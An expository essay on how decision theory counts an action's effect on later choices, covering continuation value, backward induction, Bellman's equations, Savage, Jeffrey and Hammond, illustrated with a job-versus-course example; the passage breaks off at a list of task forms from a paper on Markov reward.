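# Counting an action's effect on later choices in its utility

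## What immediate utility leaves out

In expected utility theory, the standard version of decision theory, each available action has a number, and the agent should take the action with the highest one. If that number reflects only the situation right after the action, it leaves out how the action affects later choices. An action can go well at first but lead to poor choices afterwards, or leave the agent worse off now but make good choices possible later. The usual remedy is to add the value of what the agent can still do to the value of what it already has.

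### Acts, states and outcomes

Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 book gave the theory its best-known form, described decisions in terms of acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the agent can choose. A state is a way the world might be, which the agent does not control and may be unsure about. An outcome is what the agent ends up with after choosing an act in a given state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates these terms with a walk when it might rain. The stroll is fairly comfortable with an umbrella whatever the weather, but without one it is very comfortable if it stays dry and miserable if it rains.

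Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. Suppose the very comfortable stroll has a utility of 10, the miserable one 0 and the fairly comfortable one 7, and the chance of rain is 0.4. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

- without umbrella: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- with umbrella: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 7 = 7

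So the walker should take the umbrella. If the chance of rain fell to 0.2, going without it would have an expected utility of 8, and the walker should leave it at home, even though the walker's preferences haven't changed.

Utilities show the order of someone's preferences and how large one difference in preference is compared with another. For example, someone might like Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 if she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so a utility of 10 means nothing by itself.

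### The job and the course

The walk does not affect any later choices, but many actions do. Suppose a woman is planning for the next two years. She can take a job worth 10 to her this year, after which only an ordinary job, also worth 10, will be open to her next year. Or she can take a course worth only 4 this year. She has a 0.8 probability of passing, which would let her choose next year between a skilled post worth 20 and the ordinary job. If she fails, only the ordinary job will be open to her.

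| Choice this year | Utility this year | What happens then | Open to her next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 10 | nothing uncertain | ordinary job (10) |
| Course | 4 | passes (0.8) | skilled post (20) or ordinary job (10) |
| Course | 4 | fails (0.2) | ordinary job (10) |

A decision tree is a diagram that shows the choice points, chance events and end points of such a problem in the order they occur. This one begins with a choice between the job and the course. The job branch leads straight to the ordinary job. The course branch leads to a chance event, the exam, and then to a second choice if the woman passes. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation it may reach. The woman has three policies: take the job; take the course and then the skilled post if she passes; or take the course and then the ordinary job even if she passes. The last policy will matter below, although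 it looks pointless.

Immediate utility is how good an outcome is in itself at the time it occurs, leaving aside what it leads to. By that measure the job is better, 10 against 4. It would be better by the same margin if the skilled post were worth 200, or if nobody had ever passed the exam, because the comparison leaves out all of next year's figures, including those for the job's own second year. It therefore omits each option's continuation value, which is the expected value of everything that follows from a point on, given some assumption about how the agent will then act. The total value of an action is its expected immediate utility plus its continuation value. The course gives her 6 less utility this year than the job, but offers the chance of a better menu, meaning the set of options from which she will later choose. Whether the 6 is worth giving up depends on the continuation values,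 which she can find by backward induction, solving the last choice first.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how machines can learn by trial and error, call immediate utility "reward". In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto writes the agent's objective as a sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ..., where γ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. If γ is 0, only the first term remains, and the agent would take the job. Barto notes that acting this way "can reduce access to future rewards" and leave the agent with less over the longer term.

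The job and course example sets γ at 1, which assumes that the woman gives both years equal weight and that their utilities add up. *Separability*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, explains what this assumption requires. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that when three or more attributes matter to an agent, such as what happens in each of several years, a complete and transitive ranking has an additive form exactly when it is strongly separable. Strong separability means that the agent's ranking of what happens in some years never depends on what happens in the others. Someone who would enjoy the skilled post less after a lean year violates this condition, so the figures 4 and 20 would not be enough to work out her total utility.

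### A capture that loses the game

Chess players often value pieces in points, with a queen at 9 and a knight at 3. In one old opening trap, a black bishop pins a white knight against the white queen, so the bishop can take the queen if the knight moves. White moves the knight anyway, capturing a pawn. Black can now take the queen for 9 points or the knight for 3. Taking the queen gains more points but loses the game, because White then gives check with a bishop and checkmate with the other knight. If Black takes the knight instead, best play leaves Black a pawn down but still able to fight on.

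This resembles the choice between the job and the course, but the numbers measure different things. The 10 for a year in the job is utility the woman does get, though it is an incomplete account of the job's value. A player who cares only about the result gets no utility from capturing a queen in itself. Both captures have an immediate utility of zero, and the points are a rough estimate of continuation value. So the woman who ranks the job first has left out the future, whereas the player who takes the queen has used a poor estimate of it.

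### Two kinds of number

Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, and instrumental value is the value it has because of what it helps bring about. The captured queen has only instrumental value. The course has both, since the year is worth 4 in itself and also leads to the exam.

Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), which uses "terminal" to mean final, observes that people who plan well become confused when they talk about planning. This is partly because they use the same verb for ends and means, as when a man wants to save his sister's life and wants to give her penicillin. To address this, Yudkowsky gives a small formal model with two outcomes, "sister lives" with a utility of 1 and "sister dies" with a utility of 0. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't, so the expected utilities of the two actions are 0.9 and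 0.3.

In this model, utility and expected utility are both functions that return numbers, but utility takes an outcome and expected utility takes an action. Calculating expected utility also requires the probabilities of the outcomes. Yudkowsky compares the two to data types in a programming language that will not convert one into the other.

An argument can fail if it confuses which outcomes have utility for someone with how highly she ranks an action when deciding what to do. Suppose a philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son cares only about her own states of mind. Someone objects that mothers have died pushing their sons out of the way of trucks. The philosopher replies that such a mother still acted on the importance she attached to the decision. This reply is about how highly she ranked the action, so it doesn't defend the original claim about which outcomes have utility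 for her. She can rank an action highest without wanting any feeling for herself.

A change of belief can change one kind of number without changing the other. If the brother came to think that penicillin causes pneumonia, giving it would go from the best action to the worst, but he would value his sister's survival as much as before. Similarly, if the woman learned that the skilled post no longer existed, the course would lose its main attraction, but the year itself would still be worth 4.

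Something can have final value and still not be worth having if its consequences are bad enough. Yudkowsky would withhold the penicillin if his sister's recovery led to a black hole swallowing the Earth, even though he would still value her life for its own sake. The model handles this case by treating "she recovers and then the Earth is destroyed" as one outcome with a low utility. But when outcomes include everything that follows, the model has no place for instrumental value, because actions lead directly to final outcomes with no events in between. The model includes instrumental value only when it represents how one event leads to another.

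### Why "value" covers both

The separation is less clean outside such a small model. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) takes up Savage's point that a supposedly certain outcome is really a gamble over everything that could come after it. A person who accepts a safe million dollars may still fall ill, lose the money in a lawsuit, or do far better than she hoped, so the utility of the million has to be the weighted average of those finer possibilities. Likewise, the utility of 1 for "Sister lives" might represent an even chance of a life worth 1.2 and a life worth 0.8. The utility the model assigns to the outcome would then itself be an expected utility over more detailed outcomes.

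The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a theory in which this holds at every level. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, acts and outcomes are both propositions, and the desirability of any proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. Those ways can themselves be uncertain prospects, so Jeffrey doesn't need to distinguish desirability from expected desirability. The type error that Yudkowsky complains of cannot arise in this theory, at least not in the form he gives it.

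Part of the distinction still survives. *Separability* reserves the term "value function" for the utilities of propositions that settle everything the agent ultimately cares about. Unlike other utilities, these do not depend on the agent's beliefs. For example, a monthly rent of £300 may score very well purely as a rent, while the prospect of living in a flat at that price scores badly, presumably because something must be wrong with the flat. This distinction seems more useful for choices with later consequences, because any utility that rests on beliefs about what comes next needs revising when those beliefs change.

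### What people disagree about

Few people deny that an action's effects on later choices matter, but one disagreement is over where to count them. Yudkowsky places instrumental value in the probabilities that connect actions with outcomes and regards it as a shortcut in calculation. On his view, the utility function should cover complete outcomes and needs no extra term for keeping options open. The alternative is a folded utility, which adds continuation value to the utility of present outcomes. Economists call this indirect or derived utility. For the woman, the question is whether to give being on the course a utility of 4 and count next year separately, or to give it a single utility that already includes next year.

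Under expected utility theory, the choice is the same either way, provided the number folded into the utility is the correct average. This doesn't hold for risk-weighted expected utility, a rival theory examined by Thoma and Weisberg that lets an agent give more weight to bad possibilities. In their example, a gamble has equal chances of 0, 1 and 2. Ordinary expected utility values it at 1, even if the two lower outcomes are first merged into a single outcome worth their average. With the risk weighting they use, the full gamble is worth 5/9, but merging the same two outcomes at their risk-weighted average lowers this to 4/9, so summarising part of the future changes the gamble's value.

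Complete outcomes also have a practical problem. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world, one in which the agent can look at every bridge before having to cross any. Almost nobody planning a career is in that position. Thoma and Weisberg quote the philosopher Edward McClennen, who says an agent must set a horizon somewhere and treat what lies there as final, without examining it further. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay went further and suggested, with a chess program in mind, that a "terminal" value is only the place where calculation stops. Another replied that for a chess player only wins, losses and draws are terminal. That is right about what the player wants, but a program that stops after ten moves must still assign a number to the position it has reached, and that number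 has to stand for the rest of the game. Some folding looks unavoidable for any agent that cannot calculate to the end.

The other disagreement is over which later actions to assume. Suppose the woman knows that if she passes, she will lose her nerve and take the ordinary job, worth 10, instead of the skilled post, worth 20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports three answers to problems of this kind. She could treat every path through the tree as open to her, count only the choices she predicts she will make, or hold to whatever plan looked best at the start. If she goes by her prediction, passing gains her nothing, and taking the course only loses her 6 this year.

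## Working back from later choices to the present one

Suppose instead that next year the woman will take whichever post is better for her. The standard argument starts from this assumption, which lets her work out next year's choice before this year's. An agent who will later fail to choose the best option needs a different calculation.

Passing the exam is worth 20 to her, because she will then take the skilled post. Failing it, or taking the job now, leaves her with the ordinary job at 10. She can cross out next year's choices, write these numbers in their place and compare what remains:

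- job: 10 + 10 = 20
- course: 4 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 22

The course comes out 2 ahead, although it is 6 behind on immediate utility.

She could also have compared her three complete policies. Taking the job is worth 20, taking the course and then the skilled post if she passes is worth 22, and taking the course and then the ordinary job regardless is worth 14. This method gives the same answer and takes the same amount of work in a problem this small. In larger problems, comparing whole policies soon takes far more work than working backwards. Suppose someone makes ten yearly choices between two options, and after each choice one of two things happens by chance. A policy has to specify what to choose after every possible sequence of chance outcomes, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits. The tree has only 349,525 choice points, and working backwards takes one comparison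 at each.

### Bellman's equations

The mathematician Richard Bellman gave this method its general form and called it dynamic programming. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, blamed the difficulty of comparing whole policies on "a demand for too much information". Someone carrying out a plan needs to know only what to do in the present situation, not every later decision. Bellman put this idea to use through his principle of optimality, which holds that, whatever the starting situation and first decision, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must form an optimal policy for the situation the first decision leads to.

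In the notation of reinforcement learning, the principle becomes two equations:

Q(s,a) = u(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a)

- s is the situation the agent is in, and a is an action available there.
- u(s,a) is the expected immediate utility of taking a in s.
- s′ is the situation that comes next. It may be uncertain, so E takes an average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities given s and a.
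- V(s′) is the continuation value from s′, assuming the best choices from then on. It is zero once nothing more can happen.
- γ is the discount factor, which is 1 for the woman.
- Q(s,a) is the total value of the action, and V(s) is the highest total value that any action in s has.

Each equation uses the other. To find Q for this year's actions, the woman needs V for next year's situations. To find V for those situations, she needs next year's Q, which is the utility of each post because nothing follows it.

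Bellman's most general version has no term for immediate utility, because there the agent cares only about the state in which the process ends. The two-part form appears in Bellman's allocation problem. Someone divides a quantity x between two uses, putting y into one and x − y into the other. The uses pay g(y) and h(x − y) now, and they also shrink what was put in, leaving ay + b(x − y) to divide next time, where a and b are fractions. Writing f(x) for the best total return from x, Bellman gets f(x) as the highest value, over all choices of y, of

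g(y) + h(x − y) + f(ay + b(x − y))

The first two terms are the immediate return and the last is the continuation value.

Another of Bellman's problems has an action that can end the agent's ability to act at all. Someone owns two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and one delicate machine. Each time the machine works in a mine, it either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold there or breaks beyond repair. Suppose Anaconda holds 100 units and Bonanza 50, and a successful dig extracts half of what a mine holds. The machine survives a dig in Anaconda with probability 0.6 and in Bonanza with probability 0.9. The next dig is then worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 in Anaconda but only 0.9 × 25 = 22.5 in Bonanza. Yet over two digs, one in each mine, the order matters:

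- Anaconda first: 0.6 × (50 + 0.9 × 25) = 43.5
- Bonanza first: 0.9 × (25 + 0.6 × 50) = 49.5

The owner should start with Bonanza, the mine that pays less, because the machine is then more likely to survive to dig in the other one. Bellman found a rule for this problem that requires no looking ahead. The owner divides each mine's immediate expected gain by its immediate expected loss and digs where the ratio is higher. If the loss is the chance of breaking the machine, the ratios are 30/0.4 = 75 for Anaconda and 22.5/0.1 = 225 for Bonanza. Such a ratio does not always work, and Bellman reports a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro from a more complicated process.

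Some problems have no last choice to start from. QuantEcon, a project that publishes computational economics textbooks, uses one that the economist John Rust studied in 1987. The superintendent of a bus workshop decides each month whether to replace an engine, which is expensive, or to keep it and risk a breakdown. In a much simpler version, a worn engine yields 5 a month for ever, while replacing it yields −10 this month and 8 in every later month. Let γ be 0.9. A new engine is then worth V = 8 + 0.9V, which gives V = 80. Replacing the worn one is worth −10 + 0.9 × 80 = 62, and keeping it for ever is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. The superintendent should replace it, even though that yields 15 less immediate utility. V appears on both sides of its equation, so the superintendent has to solve the equation for V instead of counting back from the end.

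### Why folding works

An outcome of the woman's choice this year consists of what the year is like and the situation it leaves her in. The outcome's folded utility is its immediate utility plus the discounted continuation value of that situation.

| Outcome this year | Immediate utility | Continuation value | Folded utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Course, passes | 4 | 20 | 24 |
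| Course, fails | 4 | 10 | 14 |

The expected folded utility of the course is 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 14 = 22, which is its Q. Next year is no longer a separate step in the problem, which now has the same form as the walk with or without an umbrella, with one choice, one uncertain event, and a number for each outcome.

In a finite tree, if the folded utilities are correct, an agent who always chooses an action with the highest expected folded utility carries out a plan that no other plan beats. Without these conditions, someone who looks only one step ahead, at numbers that summarise the rest, might take a series of sensible steps that add up to a poor plan.

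The proof is by induction on the number of choices still to come. When none remain, there is nothing to prove. Now suppose the result holds wherever at most n choices remain, so that V is the most any plan can achieve from such a situation and the agent who follows folded utility achieves it. Take a situation s with n + 1 choices remaining. Any plan from s starts with some action a and then continues in some way from each s′ that may follow. Write W(s′) for what the plan yields from s′ onwards. Then:

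value of the plan = u(s,a) + γE[W(s′)] ≤ u(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] = Q(s,a) ≤ V(s)

By the supposition, W(s′) cannot exceed V(s′), because at most n choices remain at s′. Q(s,a) cannot exceed V(s), because V(s) is the highest Q available at s. So no plan from s is worth more than V(s). An agent that follows folded utility takes an action whose Q equals V(s) and then, again by the supposition, obtains V(s′) at whichever s′ it reaches. Both inequalities are then equalities, so the agent gets exactly V(s). The result therefore holds for n + 1 choices and, by repeating this argument, for a finite tree of any size.

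The proof relies on each branch contributing separately to an average, so improving what happens after a pass can never make the whole plan worse, whatever happens after a fail. The underlying requirement is that the best choice at one final choice point must not depend on what the agent plans to do at another. The economists Gul and Lantto call this "dynamic programming solvability". Risk-weighted expected utility can violate it, which is why merging two outcomes changed the value of Thoma and Weisberg's gamble.

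The converse can fail. A plan can be the best available and still include a foolish choice, if the agent is certain not to reach the point where she would make it. If the woman were sure to pass, planning to stay in bed for a year after failing would not make her plan any worse. *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality* gives a counterexample of this kind to one reading of Bellman's principle, and recommends working from the equations instead. The equations avoid the problem because they require a best choice at every point, reachable or not.

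### Money and what it buys

Anyone who assigns a utility to money is already counting later choices, because a banknote is worth almost nothing in itself. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, the revised edition of the 1954 book, observes that a cash prize is an opportunity to choose among purchases the winner could not otherwise afford. Savage then represents the whole set of such acts by the best one, and elsewhere writes v(F) for the highest expected utility available from a set of acts F. When F is a menu, v(F) is the same quantity as V.

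The idea is much older than either Savage or Bellman. In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli described a pauper with a lottery ticket that was equally likely to pay nothing or 20,000 ducats, and asked whether it would be foolish to sell it for 9,000. Bernoulli thought not, because an extra ducat is usually worth less to someone who already has many. He also mentioned an exception, a rich prisoner who needs a relatively small sum to complete a ransom. The last few ducats are worth far more to the prisoner than the ones before them, because the prisoner's utility for money jumps at the amount that buys freedom.

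The economist Peter Hammond works through a case in which the folding is explicit. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, considers a consumer who lives for two periods and, in the first, divides a budget between goods to use now and assets that will pay for goods later. Hammond solves the second period's shopping first and substitutes the answer into the first period's problem. With one good and one asset, the consumer then maximises

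v(x,b) = −½k(x − a)² − ½S(b* − b)²

Here x is the amount of the good bought now and a is the ideal amount; b is the amount of the asset bought and b* is a target for it; k and S are positive weights. This consumer has no taste for holding assets, although the asset term looks just like such a taste. Hammond derives b* and S from later prices, later tastes, other later income and the returns on the asset. If new goods come onto the market, b* and S will generally change, but the consumer's enjoyment of the present good will not.

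### Savage's small worlds and Jeffrey's averages

Savage treated a chain of decisions as a single choice of policy, rather than using backward induction. In one example, a man finishing an omelette must decide whether to break a possibly rotten egg into the bowl with five good ones. If the egg spoils the omelette, he will need another breakfast, and someone might object that a table of acts, states and outcomes has no place for that further decision. Savage replied that the list of acts was too short and should include plans such as breaking the egg into the bowl and then having toast if the egg spoils the omelette.

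Savage connected this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." Even a picnic or a game of chess is too complicated to plan completely in advance, so Savage limited the theory to small worlds, where looking ahead is possible. He took the second proverb to mean confining attention to such a world.

Savage's account of these small worlds describes folding. Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep the money. In the small world, these are three definite outcomes. In what Savage calls the grand world, which leaves nothing out, each is a gamble, like the safe million in Thoma and Weisberg's example. The convertible's value, for instance, depends on whether Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm. As Savage writes, "A small-world consequence is a grand-world act." The convertible's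 utility in the small problem is therefore its expected utility over everything that may come of owning it, including what Jones later decides to do with it.

Savage worked out in detail how averaging an outcome's utility can mislead when the event that decides whether someone gets the outcome also affects its value. Suppose a convertible is worth 30 to Jones if the summer is hot and 10 if it is cool, and each has a probability of 0.5, so its average value is 20. Jones can have a ticket that wins the car if the summer is hot, or a ticket that wins it with a probability of 0.6 in a draw unconnected with the weather. The weather ticket is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15, because it wins the car only when the car is worth 30. The draw ticket is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12, so Jones should prefer the weather ticket. Using the average of 20 for both tickets would value the weather ticket at only 0.5 × 20 = 10 and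 wrongly favor the draw. An observer who assumed that "a convertible" had a single utility would conclude from Jones's bets that Jones thought a hot summer had a probability of 0.75.

Savage showed in general that a small world can satisfy all the axioms and still give the wrong probabilities in this way. The probabilities are right if the events in the small world have no bearing on how much better one prize is than another, as with the numbers drawn in an ordinary lottery. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in practice, but he had no usable test and called the lack of one "ground for caution". Jones can avoid the error by listing a convertible in a hot summer and a convertible in a cool one as separate outcomes.

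In Jeffrey's theory, every desirability is already an average of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes the desirability of a proposition p as

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

The sum runs over the pᵢ, the mutually exclusive ways p could be true, which together cover every possibility. Each one's desirability is weighted by its probability given p. Let p be "she takes the course". If she takes it, she has a 0.8 chance of passing and a 0.2 chance of failing. Taking it and passing has desirability 24, and taking it and failing has desirability 14, so the desirability of p is 24 × 0.8 + 14 × 0.2 = 22. There is no need to add continuation value separately, because the desirability of "she takes the course and passes" already accounts for whatever would follow.

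Jeffrey's equation uses an average where Bellman's uses a maximum. If she takes the course and passes, she could then take either the skilled post or the ordinary job, so the desirability of "She takes the course and passes" is 24 only if she is certain to take the skilled post. The two methods agree for an agent who is sure of choosing best later, but can differ otherwise.

### Hammond's defence

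So far, the argument for working backwards is that it finds the plan with the highest expected utility. Someone who doubts that we should maximise expected utility will want another reason, and Hammond has spent several decades developing one.

Hammond writes v(T) for the evaluation of a decision tree T, and finds it by working back through four kinds of point:

- At an end point, v is the expected utility of the consequence there.
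- At a chance event with known probabilities, v is the average of the values of the branches, weighted by those probabilities.
- At an uncertain event without known probabilities, v is the same average weighted by the agent's own probabilities, updated on what has happened so far.
- At a choice point, v is the value of the best branch.

Hammond places every consequence at the end of the tree, so each of the woman's end points has a total utility for both years. Taking the job gives 20, the course followed by the skilled post gives 24, and the course followed by the ordinary job gives 14. The choice after a pass is worth 24, so the exam is worth 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 14 = 22. This is more than the 20 from taking the job, so the whole tree is also worth 22. When utilities add up over time, this method gives the same answer as Bellman's equations.

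Hammond's argument for these rules, from a 1988 paper, starts from how a person behaves in decision trees and doesn't assume that anyone maximises anything. Hammond endorsed the summary of the paper that Grilo (2026) posted in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. The central premise, consequentialism, is that if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both. *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) quotes Hammond as saying that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to those consequences. Another premise, consistency, requires a person who reaches a choice point to treat what lies ahead exactly as if it were a fresh problem. Hammond also assumes that the person has some acceptable option at every choice point of every finite tree that can be built from the consequences.

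Hammond derives from these premises a complete and transitive ranking of prospects that satisfies the independence axiom. Under this axiom, a person who prefers one prospect to another still prefers it when both are mixed with the same third prospect in the same proportion. If small changes in probability also never make an acceptable option abruptly unacceptable, the person maximises expected utility.

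A puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953 shows how the premises do this. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, there are two pairs of lotteries to choose from:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
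| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁, because it is certain, but prefer L₃ to L₄, because they are likely to get nothing anyway and might as well try for the larger prize. Each pair can be turned into a tree in which the person first learns whether the ticket is above 34. If it is, the person gets the amount in the last column. Otherwise, the person chooses between $2,400 for certain and a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. This choice is identical in both trees, so by consistency the person must make it the same way in both. By consequentialism, choosing before the draw must lead to the same consequences as choosing after learning whether the ticket is above 34. So anyone who takes L₂ must also take L₄, and the popular pair of preferences violates the premises.

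People who hold the popular preferences can reply that the later choices aren't identical. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 feels worse than getting nothing in a lottery that would probably have paid nothing anyway. Hammond's framework can accommodate this because, according to Grilo's summary, the description of the consequences should cover anything that ought to affect the decision, including regret. The two trees then have different consequences and the conflict disappears. But the more freely people redescribe consequences, the less the premises rule out. The argument seems strongest against someone who agrees that only the money matters and still wants L₂ and L₃.

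Anthony DiGiovanni, commenting on Grilo's summary, raised the different objection that the theorem shows how one can represent a person's behaviour, not how the person should deliberate. Grilo agreed. Someone who finds two options incomparable and picks one arbitrarily behaves just like someone who finds them equally good, and both are indifferent under the theorem. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a person must have a precise number for every branch before choosing, but it does support the narrower point that someone who has such numbers should combine them by working backwards.

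Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, later rebuilt the argument around regret. He borrows Savage's example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56. A radio would raise the price to $2,228.41, and the difference looks trifling next to the price of the car. The man then realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Buying it with the car would be a mistake he could have foreseen, rather than bad luck. Hammond proves that preferences between pairs of prospects can guide someone through every finite tree without mistakes of this kind only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, under which results that two acts share don't affect how they compare. The argument depends on much the same premise as in 1988, that a person who would choose differently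 once part of the uncertainty was over has to regard one of the two choices as an error. Defenders of Allais's preferences deny this.

### What the folded number depends on

V(s′) is a single number for a whole situation, so the description of the situation has to include everything that affects what the agent can do later, how likely the results are and how good they will be. "Passed the exam" is enough for the woman only if the skilled post is open to everyone who passes. If the post also requires moving to another city, the continuation value of a pass depends on her savings, so the description has to include them. In the example of Jones's convertible, the description had to include the weather for the same reason. The timing of information also matters, because the value of 20 after a pass assumes that she will know her result before she has to choose a post.

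Even with a complete description, a folded utility is correct only for the aims, beliefs and opportunities that went into it. Suppose the skilled post falls in value from 20 to 12. A pass is now worth 12, and the comparison becomes:

- job: 10 + 10 = 20
- course: 4 + 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 10 = 15.6

She should now take the job, because the folded utility of taking the course and passing has dropped from 24 to 16. If she had remembered only that the course was worth 22, she would choose wrongly and couldn't notice the mistake. If she had kept the 4 separate from the later figures, she could have corrected the one that changed. If the other figures stay the same, the course is better only when the skilled post is worth more than 17.5.

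A change in her beliefs can have the same effect. If the post is again worth 20 but she thinks she has only an even chance of passing, the course is worth 19 and the job is again the better choice. A new opportunity elsewhere in the tree can also have this effect. If people who take the job now could move next year to a post worth 15, the job would be worth 25. Her aims matter too, because the 20 reflects how much she wants skilled work, and she may come to want it less.

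The course's value can fall only so far, however. If the skilled post were worth only 6, she would take the ordinary job after passing, so a pass would still be worth 10 and the course 14. V is the value of the best option on the menu, so making one option worse can lower V by no more than the gap between that option and the next best.

### When immediate utility is enough

In Bellman's equation for Q, only two terms can differ between actions, u(s,a) and γE[V(s′)]. If the expected continuation value is the same for every action, it cannot change their order, and immediate utility alone gives the right choice. This is the case when present actions do not affect later options, chances or payoffs. The woman's course affects her options, because passing opens the skilled post. Studying in the evenings would affect her chances. Digging in Anaconda affects payoffs, because it leaves less gold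 there for next time.

Immediate utility can also give the right answer when continuation values differ, if the difference is too small to outweigh the difference in immediate utility. With the skilled post at 12, the course has a continuation value of 11.6 against the job's 10, and this advantage of 1.6 does not make up for the 6 she loses this year by taking the course. But she has to estimate the later figures to know that she can safely ignore them. With the post at 20, the advantage is 8, and ignoring it leads her to the wrong choice.

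The bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a standard case in reinforcement learning with no later situations to consider. McGill University's *Lecture 10* (2026) describes it as finding the best policy in a one-step decision problem. A gambler who knows the odds of several machines, and whose plays don't change them, should play the one that pays best on average. If the gambler has to learn the odds by playing, each pull also gives information that can improve later choices, so a machine that looks slightly worse may be the better one to try.

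## Deciding what an outcome must record

Once the skilled post required a move, the description of the woman's situation had to include her savings, because they affected what she could do next year. An outcome may also need to record things that have no effect on her later options, because she cares about them. A utility function is rich enough if it never treats two things as the same outcome when one is better by the agent's own standards.

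### From the situation reached to the menu

The least detailed description records only the situation an action leads to. Suppose the woman can pass the exam by studying or by copying from a neighbour without anyone ever finding out. Both lead to the same certificate and posts, so a utility function over situations gives them the same score. If she minds cheating, the function must also depend on the action. Bellman's equations allow this, since u(s,a) depends on both the situation and the action.

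Situation and action together are still not enough to score an outcome for someone who keeps promises. In the version of the problem where the skilled post is worth only 12, the job has a total value of 20 and the course 15.6. Suppose breaking a promise lowers an option's value by 5. She should take the job if she has made no promise, but if she promised a friend last month that they would take the course together, the job is worth only 15 and she should take the course. Her money, qualifications and prospects are the same in both cases, and taking the job leads to the same ordinary job next year, so no single number for that action can be right in both. The utility function therefore has to score histories, which are whole sequences of situations and actions. She could instead add "has promised" to the description of her present situation, as she did with her savings, but if she kept adding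 everything that might matter, she would end up with the whole history.

A history of what someone did and what came of it can leave out what else they could have done. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. Sightseeing bores Maurice and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. His preferences look like a cycle if we count staying at home as a single outcome. If we count it as two, his outcomes from best to worst are staying at home after turning down Rome, going to Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home after turning down mountaineering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome's general view is that an option's description should include the context of the choice if that context affects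 the option.

Regret can produce a similar cycle. Suppose three investments pay the following amounts, depending on which of three equally likely events happens:

| Investment | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose three investments, A, B and C, each pay 2 on average across three equally likely events. An investor choosing between two of them feels regret if the other one pays more, and her regret is the square of the shortfall. If she takes A rather than B, she falls short by 1 in two of the three events, an average regret of 2/3. If she takes B, she falls short by 2 in one event, an average regret of 4/3. So she takes A over B, and by the same arithmetic she takes B over C and C over A. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that choices can look intransitive like this if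 outcomes leave out what the other options would have brought. The cycle disappears if outcomes record what the other option paid, so that "received 2 when B paid 3" and "received 2 when C paid 1" count as different outcomes.

It isn't always clear which options belong on the menu. Someone who has gone to a Chinese restaurant can no longer eat at the Italian one across town, but she may or may not still regret missing it. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) handles such cases by giving the agent preferences over whole decision trees rather than only over plans.

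The menu still ahead can matter too. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) treats buying a $100 ticket as choosing a menu of two outcomes, going to the game or staying at home, with the $100 spent either way. The buyer wants the purchase to have been sensible, so she may go to a game that she would have skipped if the ticket had been a gift. In a model by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer, later temptation instead affects the earlier choice. A dieter might prefer a café that serves only salad to one that also serves cake, even if she would order salad in both, because resisting the cake is unpleasant. Recording only what she ate would not distinguish the two cafés. In David Kreps's theory, by contrast, people want more options because they are unsure of their later tastes.

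### What a step-by-step reward can express

Richer outcomes make calculation harder, because the utility of each step in Bellman's equations depends only on the present situation and action. Researchers in reinforcement learning call a reward "Markov" if it depends only on the agent's latest experience and not on the earlier history. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such a reward can capture. They imagine that Alice has a task in mind and has to write a reward function that will get Bob to do it. Her task can take one of three forms:

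- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be equally good and better than every other policy
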